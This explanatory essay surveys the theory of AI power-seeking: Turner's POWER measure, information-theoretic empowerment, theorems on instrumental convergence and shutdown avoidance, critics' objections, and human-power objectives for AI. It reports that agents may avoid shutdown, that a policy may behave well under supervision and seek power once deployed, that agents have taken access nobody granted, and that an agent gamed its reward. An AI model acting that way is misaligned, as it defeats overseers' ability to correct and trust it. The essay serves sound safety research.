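# Protecting human power as a counterweight to AI power-seeking

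## The question and the two measures of power

In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, "power" usually means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with most things they might want to do, and being locked in a cell takes it away. Two of the field's main worries concern power. One is that a capable AI system might gather power whatever task its designers set, because resources and continued operation help with nearly every task. The other is that people might lose power without any dramatic event. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes how human control can erode through many small, individually unremarkable transfers to AI agents.

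Because power helps with almost any goal, AI systems may seek it. For the same reason, an AI can do a person good by keeping that person's power high, without first finding out what the person wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building AI agents on this principle. These agents hold no beliefs about which goals people actually have, partly because human preferences change and are hard to identify from behaviour. A human-power objective of this kind scores the AI by how much power humans have, regardless of what they currently want.

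It is not obvious that such an objective would offset the AI's reasons to gain power of its own. An AI that is no longer running cannot protect anyone's power, so the general argument for self-preservation seems to apply to this AI too.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro gave an early statement of that general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being modified. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to the example of a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off, even if nobody has built in a fear of death.

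In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so. He also claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together, these claims explain much of the alarm, since intelligence alone then gives no assurance of good goals. They also allow for an AI whose final goal is somebody else's power. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and a human-power objective is one possible way to counteract them.

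The argument had critics from the start. Some, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected its proponents of projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace these competing intuitions with mathematics, which required an exact definition of power.

### Optimal value and POWER

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and the rules of the environment determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. A *reward function* specifies the goal separately by assigning a number to each state. For example, a reward function that assigns 1 to every state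 where the tea is ready, and 0 to every other state, represents the goal of having tea.

Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, and in this model later rewards count for less. The reward at the next step is multiplied by the *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The *optimal value* of a state s, written V\*(s), is the largest discounted total that an agent can expect from s under any policy, for a given reward function R. Roughly, it measures how well an agent that made no mistakes could do at the goal R starting from s.

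Turner and colleagues take from philosophy the "dispositional" view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value concerns only one goal, so the obvious way to express this view mathematically is to average optimal value over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution.

This almost works. One trouble is that the average includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the agent has no control over where it already is. The other is that the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Consider a dead end, a state that the agent can never leave, with a reward that averages ½ across the reward functions. Its average optimal value is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, though the agent has no choice to make in either case. Turner and colleagues therefore correct the average, and write the corrected quantity in capitals:

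POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The E stands for the average over reward functions. The subtraction inside the brackets removes the reward for the present state, leaving the rewards from the next step onward, weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front is the inverse of that sum. POWER is therefore a weighted average of reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards themselves, and it no longer grows without bound as the agent becomes more patient.

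Their running example gives every state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same state's reward forever. That reward averages ½, so the dead end has a POWER of ½ whatever the discount rate. In another state, the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there forever. For any given reward function, it will settle in the state with the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages ⅔, so this state has a POWER of ⅔.

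A choice adds more POWER if it lasts. In the same example, the agent can move from one state to a neighbour but must return on the next step. When the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. This state's POWER is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, which is between the values for the dead end and the lasting choice.

Each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before. With k lasting options one step away, the best of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 for four options and 0.9 for nine. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER never exceeds the expected highest reward among all states in the environment. An agent reaches this limit if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there.

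POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. Suppose the only reward function gives a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 elsewhere. Then the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. This is why the theorems on power-seeking are stated for *most* reward functions. Because of the same dependence, somebody has to decide which goals count when measuring a human's power.

### Empowerment

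The other measure is older and came out of research on how organisms and robots adapt. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could guide any creature or machine, in place of scoring functions that designers tune by hand for each task. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the balance of a bank account seem unrelated but all bring more options. So does mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player, and a breakthrough in Othello strategy came when players learned to value it. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment* (2013), point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they can tell this without imagining the rest of their lives with and without one.

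Simply counting the available actions will not do as a measure of control. Two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues took their solution from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treat the agent's actions as the message sent and what the agent later senses as the message received. The *mutual information* between the two is the number of bits that the received message carries, on average, about the sent one. It depends on how often the sender uses each message. The *channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any pattern of sending can achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations:

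empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, I is the mutual information, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions don't affect what it senses.

Suppose a person faces k buttons, each of which is certain to bring about a different outcome. An observer who sees only the outcome can tell which button the person pressed. If the person presses the buttons equally often, the outcome conveys log₂ k bits of information about the choice, and no other pattern of pressing conveys more. This maximum is the person's empowerment, which is zero bits with one button, one bit with two, and three bits with eight. If four of the eight buttons duplicate the other four, only four distinct outcomes remain, and empowerment drops to two bits.

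Unreliability reduces channel capacity considerably. If each of two buttons produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other button's outcome one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits, just over half the 1 bit that two perfectly reliable buttons would give.

Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. Researchers first illustrated the measure with mazes, where many sequences of actions lead to the same outcome. An agent on a grid can step in four directions or stand still, so it has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. On an open floor with no wall nearby, these lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits, whereas counting sequences would give 11.6. Near a wall or in a corridor, the agent can reach fewer squares, so its empowerment is lower.

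Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it, as Salge and colleagues stress. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker. Empowerment in the original sense is high at the summit, where the hiker has many trails to choose from. People sometimes confuse it with *effective empowerment*, which measures the use of that choice, as when the hiker sets off down a trail. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's choices carry under the policy it actually follows, with no maximum taken. A hiker who pursues high empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, while one who pursues high effective empowerment walks down by different routes.

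Later researchers have varied the definition in other ways. In the 2005 version, the agent fixes all n actions in advance, but a later version lets it adjust its actions to what it observes along the way. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prefer the later version for its generality in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Many authors also use states of the world instead of sensor readings.

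In simple cases, POWER and empowerment rank situations alike. If the outcomes last, the person with k buttons has a POWER of k/(k + 1) under uniform rewards and an empowerment of log₂ k bits, and both rise with k. But going from 100 options to 200 adds a full bit of empowerment and barely changes POWER. More fundamentally, POWER averages over goals, while the definition of empowerment contains none. The two measures sometimes disagree outright, and these cases matter most when the power is a human's.

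### A human's power in the hands of an AI

Both definitions can also be applied to a human, with the AI treated as part of the human's environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a human's empowerment this way, averaging the robot's behaviour into the environment. The human's power therefore depends partly on the AI's policy.

Suppose an AI controls the locks on four doors, each leading to a different room where a person could stay. If it unlocks whichever door the person walks up to, the person has two bits of empowerment. If it instead picks a room at random and steers the person there, the person may still end up in any of the four but has zero bits, because their choice doesn't affect where they end up. Their POWER under uniform rewards falls from ⅘ to ½, the same as in a dead end. The AI gives up nothing by opening doors in this example, and the disagreement arises in cases where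 it would have to give something up.

Heitzig and Potham regard human power as a workable counterweight. They cautiously suggest that an AI might be both beneficial and safer than one that maximizes a direct measure of utility if it *softly* maximizes a suitable measure of human power, meaning that it chooses better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always take the best-scoring one. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work consistent with this view, in which agents built to minimize a human's empowerment behave as adversaries and agents built to maximize it behave helpfully.

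But control may be scarce. Money, energy and computing hardware are limited, and a switch that turns the AI off gives power to whoever holds it. The power-scarcity claim is that when several agents share an environment, one agent's gain in power tends to be another's loss. Turner and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that optimal policies of patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. If this is right, an AI with its own task and an instruction to keep humans powerful has to draw on the same limited supply of power for both.

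The existing theorems may also not settle the matter either way. Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely, and they say that this does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the quantities they study is a safe objective by itself. A sceptic can accept all the published mathematics and still point out that harm to other agents remains a conjecture, because the model behind the theorems has only one agent and no human who could lose anything.

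## What the power-seeking theorems prove about AI

Turner and colleagues use a counting argument to connect optimal policies to power, and a small example shows nearly all of it. An agent in a corridor has two actions. One switches it off for good. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, A, B and C, and the agent can settle permanently in any one of them. Suppose the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. A reward function then reduces to four numbers, one for being switched off and one for each room.

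If a reward function gives 10 for being off, 5 for room A, 2 for room B and 0 for room C, the optimal policy is to switch off. Swapping the numbers for being off and room A makes it optimal to stay on, and so does swapping the number for being off with that of room B or room C. So each reward function that favours switching off has three relabelled partners that favour staying on, and no two such functions share a partner. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. Being off gets the highest number in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18.

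In the general theorem, each action opens up a set of possible futures, and a future records how often the agent visits each state. A larger set contains a *copy* of a smaller one if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. Suppose that under some reward function the best future in the smaller set is worth 10 and every future in the larger set is worth less. Applying the same swaps to the rewards reverses this preference, because the copy of the best future is in the larger set and is now worth 10, while each future in the smaller set is now worth what its copy used to be worth, which was less than 10. Repeating the swaps restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. At least as many relabelled reward functions therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

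Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. They prove that patient agents tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay. An agent may still pass through such a state, as when a robot idles for a moment in the centre of a room. But an agent that is off can't go anywhere else, so it can avoid ending up in that state only by never entering it. The same reasoning shows that in the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

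### What "most" means

"Most" refers to a count of the relabelled versions of a reward function. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. Each version counts once, however odd it is as a goal. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and they note that in practice people may be likelier to specify some versions than others. The 18 out of 24 in the example would mean a 75% probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if all 24 versions were equally likely, and designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards at random.

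The argument also requires an exact match between futures. Suppose each room's door jams one time in ten and leaves the agent stuck in the hall forever. Trying to settle in room A now has a 90% chance of ending there and a 10% chance of ending in the hall. Being off is a certain outcome, and swapping names can't turn it into a gamble. The theorem therefore no longer applies, although little seems to have changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their condition hard to meet, and leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

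The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall, and relabelling favours neither. A version of the result holds for every discount rate, but it requires the copy to match step by step, which few environments allow.

Most goals can favor moving to a state with less POWER, so the result isn't a tautology, even though POWER averages optimal value and optimal policies maximize value. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples with uniform rewards, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of ¾ and a state with a POWER of ⅔, and moving to the more powerful state is optimal with a probability of only ⅓. This can happen because POWER is a mean over goals, so a few goals that gain a lot from one state can raise its POWER above that of the state most goals favor.

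### Agents that are not optimal

Learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they beat every human. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It treats decision-making as a black box with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and studies how the choice varies with the setting. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes the first set more likely, some shuffle of that setting makes the second set more likely. If n different shuffles do this, always give a permitted setting, and never give the same setting twice, then among the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour the second set as favour the first. This settles whether more copies mean a stronger tendency, which the earlier paper had left open. The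 three rooms allow three swaps, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

Maximizing utility is retargetable in this sense, but so are much cruder procedures. In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (the ghost, a cherry and an apple), a procedure that picks an ending at random survives two times in three. A procedure that takes a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only on 1 survives on five of the six settings. Neither procedure wants anything. A stubborn procedure that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. The result is impressively broad, but its breadth also shows how little the word "seek" implies here. A random picker "tends to seek power" only because Pac-Man survives in more of the endings.

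Whether most settings of a decision procedure lead to survival depends on whether they assign values to actions or to later outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, the player has five actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down the ladder at the start. If the settings assign values to actions, most will lead the player to choose one of the other four and die. If they assign values to later outcomes, most will lead it to climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli worry mainly about retargetability over outcomes, which they suspect is greater in better training methods. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method that searches far more thoroughly, probably can learn to go to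 many different places as the reward changes. Turner and Tadepalli thought agents weren't dangerous in 2022 for the same reason, because they couldn't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to keep running against their designers' wishes.

They themselves call the step from games to real-world agents speculation. A footnote gives Turner's reservation that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, a theorem about reward functions describes an input to training but doesn't establish which goals the trained network will have.

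### Trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar work on this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent learns some goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. The only requirement is that what the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. They call the set of all such goals the *training-compatible goal set*. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both in the set. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

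Suppose the trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that from here it can't get back to any state it visited in training. Shuffling the rewards of the unfamiliar states therefore leaves a goal training-compatible, and the counting argument applies within the set of training-compatible goals. The swap exchanges the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If the discounted visits to the other state add up to more than one, the swap turns a goal that favours shutdown into a goal that opposes it. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that have a preference either way favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states. The condition on visits is easy to meet. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever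 qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent can't return to familiar states. If it can, some of the swaps may produce goals that no longer fit the training record. The second is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which is what makes the 90% a probability. If training favours simple goals, or goals close to what the designers asked for, counting goals doesn't give the probability. Krakovna and Kramar list both among the assumptions they would like later work to relax.

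### The sceptics' case

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the proofs but argues that they don't justify the fear of catastrophe. The claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help with many goals, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own aims, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems concern options and shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anybody.

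Thorstad also objects to the use of relabelling. An agent acts on the reward function it has and has no reason to care what it would do under a shuffled one. The count would therefore have to measure how easily designers or circumstances could have produced a different function, but the theorems contain no assumptions about designers. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most relabellings of the true moral values favour one of the three wrongs, but that is no reason to expect a minimally decent agent to commit any of them.

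His most effective example is the Dreamland problem, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the corridor example, the off state could become nine such states, each a different way of counting sheep. The agent would then have twelve places to settle, nine of them in Dreamland, so three quarters of the relabellings would favour going there, whereas three quarters originally favoured staying on. If a sensible agent would treat the nine states as much the same, then we can learn little about what agents value from the number of states, and the original count is no better evidence than the new one. If the agent really would prefer Dreamland, then offering it one is an easy way to keep it from causing harm.

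A defender can answer that Dreamland differs from shutdown because an agent that is off has no choices left. That seems right about power, but it doesn't justify inferring the likely goals of real systems from the number of states, and any prediction about those systems needs that inference.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's basic desires are random. Even then, he finds that the agent would be biased only towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. These biases may also be slight. Gallow explained in an online reply to a reader that an agent choosing among N options is biased towards one if its probability of choosing it is above 1/N, so with ten options anything over 10% counts. He would still put a very low probability on such an agent taking steps to eliminate others. According to Thorstad,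 Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Critics have replied that Gallow's models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources, and that they treat the value of each possible world as independent of the rest, whereas similar worlds usually have similar value under real goals.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Arguments of this kind assume that some means "promote" many goals, so they need an account of what promoting a goal is. It isn't obvious that defining it as raising the probability of success is adequate.

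### What survives of instrumental convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the thesis while assuming less about the agent's goals and surroundings. His agent moves through a decision tree in which each position offers a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as extra money might, then any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose that position and accept some small risk to reach it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can get roughly the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

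Relabelling works less well in this framework. Suppose one option leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. A second option lets the agent choose between the probabilities (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). If outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, the second option contains a copy of the first plus an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it benefits only agents that would have taken the second option without it.

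Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to have limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The exception makes sense because an agent with that much power could bring about nearly everything its other options offer. The case for expecting AI to seek power is therefore stronger for the systems people fear most than for systems with modest choices.

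Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could also reinforce misaligned goals. A policy with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize misbehaviour. Training would reward that behaviour and reinforce the goals behind it, and after deployment the policy would seek power more directly. If so, even careful designers could approve of a policy's behaviour in training and still end up with one that has the wrong goals.

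Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some misalignment is almost certain and proves little, since a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. The power-seeking argument requires agents that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. The known failures are much smaller and often come from very simple systems, such as an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would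 do over a long task with real means to act.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an incident report on AI agents. This and other incident reports from that year can show that agents with ordinary tasks sometimes take access nobody gave them, but not that most goals would have led to the same behaviour or that the agents would have gone as far as disempowering people.

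Part of the disagreement is about how much anyone has to prove. Thorstad wants reasons to think that catastrophic power-seeking is *likely* across a wide range of agents. Tarsney reconstructs the worry as a weaker claim that if a tendency to seek power is the default, and it is hard to verify before deployment that training has removed it, then nobody should be extremely confident that it is gone. The theorems lend some support to this weaker claim but very little to the claim that catastrophe is likely.

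### What a human-power objective needs from the theorems

An AI that protects a person's power relies only on the claim that having options helps with most of the goals a person might have. This is weaker than the disputed claim that agents tend to pursue power. Thorstad says there is no doubt that money serves many of his goals. His scruples against robbing a bank give him no reason to turn down money he can get honestly.

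Thorstad's discussion of an older theorem also suggests how the same mathematics could work in people's favour. In a 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent divides resources between regions of the universe and strips a region whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the value it places on what is there. How much weight the agent gives each region is an input to the model. As Thorstad observes, if designers put a large weight on the region where humans live, the theorem implies that the agent moves resources into that region. The agent still gathers resources in this case.

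The same problem with counting arises when measuring human power. An AI that scores a person's power by the number of states they can reach could raise the score by adding trivial options, such as nine ways to count sheep. Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter to people, and that can't be derived from symmetry.

The gap between ideal and actual agents carries over too, in two places. The first is the person, because POWER assumes the best policy that exists, whether or not the person could find it. Turner and colleagues note that one of the policies open to someone who buys a lottery ticket picks the right number, yet nobody would say that person has the power to win. In their example, one state gives access to two destinations that are easy to find. Another gives access to three, but two of these can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical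 number. POWER tends to be higher in the second state, but an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions has more real control in the first. They sketch a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Without a correction like this, an AI might steer people towards options that they will never discover.

The other place is the AI, because training it on a human-power objective doesn't guarantee that it learns that objective. Suppose the AI controlled the doors it kept open for a person throughout training. "Keep the person's doors open" and "keep control of the doors" would both fit its training, just as "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both did in CoinRun. The count by Krakovna and Kramar would then apply to this AI as much as to any other.

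Even if the AI learns exactly the intended goal, a count over relabellings can't show how it will behave, because its goal is one particular reward function and the theorems allow exceptions. Whether this AI would accept shutdown depends on how much power the person would have with the AI off.

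## How the measures compare when the power is a human's

POWER and empowerment both rise with the number k of a person's reliable options, so an AI protecting either quantity would keep options open. Under uniform rewards, POWER is k/(k + 1), while empowerment is log₂ k bits. Because they rise at different rates, they can rank choices differently when an outcome depends on chance. Suppose an AI can give a person three options for certain, or toss a coin that leaves the person with either one option or ten. The coin toss gives lower average POWER than the three certain options (0.70 versus 0.75) but higher average empowerment (1.66 bits versus 1.58). An AI that maximizes average POWER would therefore provide the three options, and one that maximizes average empowerment would toss the coin.

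### Two menus

In an invented example, the measures rank two situations in opposite orders. Menu A has two outcomes, and the person always gets the one they choose. Menu B has four, and the person gets the one they choose with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets one of the other three at random. All the outcomes last.

Under uniform rewards, Menu A has a POWER of ⅔ (about 0.67). On Menu B, the best of the four outcomes is worth 0.8 on average, and the other three average 0.4. Someone who always asks for the best outcome can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, so POWER is higher for Menu B. Menu A has an empowerment of 1 bit. Menu B would have 2 bits if it were reliable, but its mistakes reduce this by 1.04 bits to 0.96, so empowerment is slightly higher for Menu A.

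POWER is higher for Menu B because it includes the value of the wrong outcome. If that outcome were worth nothing, Menu B would score only 0.64. Empowerment doesn't depend on how good the wrong outcome is. It is lower for Menu B because an observer who sees the outcome can no longer be sure what the person chose. The measures disagree whenever Menu B's reliability is between 67% and about 81%, so the disagreement doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers.

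Which ranking suits a person depends on how much a mistake would harm them. Somebody who likes most food is probably better off with four dishes and an occasional mix-up, while somebody with a severe allergy may prefer two dishes that always arrive as ordered. POWER can reflect the allergy if it is calculated with a different distribution of reward functions. Empowerment doesn't take values into account, so it is the same for both diners.

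### Where empowerment goes wrong

Turner and colleagues describe several small environments in which they think empowerment gives the wrong verdict. Empowerment is measured after a chosen number of steps, n, and in one environment it keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even. The same would happen for a person who can visit either of two places but must return home after each visit. Starting from home, they could be in either place after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit, but are always at home after an even number, which gives 0. Their empowerment therefore never settles on a long-run value. POWER counts every step, with gradually less weight on later ones, and with uniformly distributed rewards it approaches 7/12 as this person becomes more patient.

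In another of their cases, a traveller passes through one of two towns and then settles in one of two cities. On a restricted road network each town leads to only one city, and on a full network both towns lead to both cities. The traveller can be in either town after one step and in either city after two or more, so empowerment is 1 bit on both networks at every horizon. But only the full network lets the traveller choose the town and the city independently, so POWER is higher there. With γ = ½ and uniform rewards, it is 0.67 on the full network and 0.62 on the restricted one.

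Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could handle such cases if it measured how much the actions affect the whole sequence of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version, in which the traveller has 1 bit of empowerment with two possible routes and 2 bits with four.

Even with this repair, a more serious problem remains, which is that a person can have a great deal of influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an environment where a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which controls respond. If the robot activates a board of seven switches and blocks the way to the goals, the person can flip any switch or do nothing at each move. This allows 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but the person can't attain any goal. If the robot instead freezes the switches and clears the way, the person can attain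 whichever goal they have. They can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none of them, so there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches and block the goals, and adding more switches would widen the difference in empowerment between the two options.

POWER has the same problem. Seven switches have 128 settings, and if every setting gets its own random reward, a patient person at the switchboard has a POWER close to 1. POWER gives the right answer only if the reward functions don't depend on the switches.

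### Counting the goals a person can attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from goals instead. A goal is a set of states, any of which satisfies it. For each possible goal, the person's capability C is the discounted probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it. C is 1 if the present state satisfies the goal and 0 if the process has ended without satisfying it. Otherwise, C is its expected value at the next step multiplied by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, if the person would reach a goal in two steps with a probability of 0.8, their capability for that goal is 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65.

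A person's individual power combines these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment. To calculate this power, an AI needs a model of how the person would act on each goal.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this form from axioms. The axioms for capability require, among other things, that it depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events and that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. The axioms allow the discounted probability but don't require it. Heitzig and Potham call their final step a pragmatic choice of the simplest function that fits, so the formula is a reasonable convention.

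The axioms for combining capabilities are more restrictive. The names of the goals must not matter, more capability for any goal must mean more power, and adding an unreachable goal must leave power unchanged. If two situations give the same capability for some goal, that goal must not affect which situation gives more power. Together, these axioms make power depend on a sum with one term per goal.

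Heitzig and Potham also require a preference for reliability, so that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This is why ζ must exceed 1. With ζ = 2, one certain goal and one impossible goal give 0 bits, while two goals at 50% each give −1 bit. Under another axiom, delaying everything equally must not change any ranking, so each term must be a power of C. The last axiom requires the power from two unrelated areas of life to add up, which only a logarithm achieves. For example, if a person has four options at work and eight at home, the 32 combinations should give 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

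The argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is less compelling. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will with a person who gets one of them at random whatever they do. They suggest that the measure should be as far above zero in the first case as it is below zero in the second, which holds only at ζ = 2. Without discounting, the measure then compares with the others as follows.

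| Situation | POWER, uniform rewards | Empowerment, bits | Goal-attainment power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A: two certain outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Menu B: four outcomes, 80% reliable | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| The AI always sends the person to the same one of four rooms | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI sends the person to one of four rooms at random | 0.50 | 0 | −2.00 |

Goal-attainment power agrees with POWER about the menus, but when ζ is above about 3.1, the premium on reliability is large enough to put Menu A ahead. Its results in the last two rows are harder to defend, because it puts the two people two bits apart even though neither has any say in where they go. This happens because capability, the chance that a goal comes about when the person pursues it, includes the chance that it would have come about anyway.

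To avoid choosing a list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest a version in which every state counts as a goal, but this can produce odd results. In a corridor of eight states with no turnings, a person at the start will pass through all of them. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, that person has 2.10 bits of power without making any choice, slightly more than the 2.08 bits of someone who can step into any of four rooms. This version also counts every setting of the switchboard as a goal, so it reintroduces the problem that goals were supposed to solve.

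Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the corridor problem by counting only the first goal that a course of events satisfies. They present this as a device for analysis and don't claim that people care about the order of outcomes. For goals that overlap, they compare how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy it by chance. That comparison seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "power" because it doesn't count things that would have happened anyway.

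### A bound that fails for fallible people

Heitzig and Potham prove in Proposition 3 that, in one special case, a person's goal-attainment power is at least as large as their empowerment. In this case, the person makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want. For example, if two buttons each work nine times in ten, goal-attainment power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

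The proof uses the fact that mutual information equals the average distance, in a technical sense, between the mix of outcomes each action produces and the overall mix. Measuring from any other mix cannot lower that average. Heitzig and Potham measure from a mix in which each outcome's share is proportional to the person's best chance of getting it. The distance for every action is then at most the logarithm of the sum of those best chances, and that logarithm is the person's goal-attainment power.

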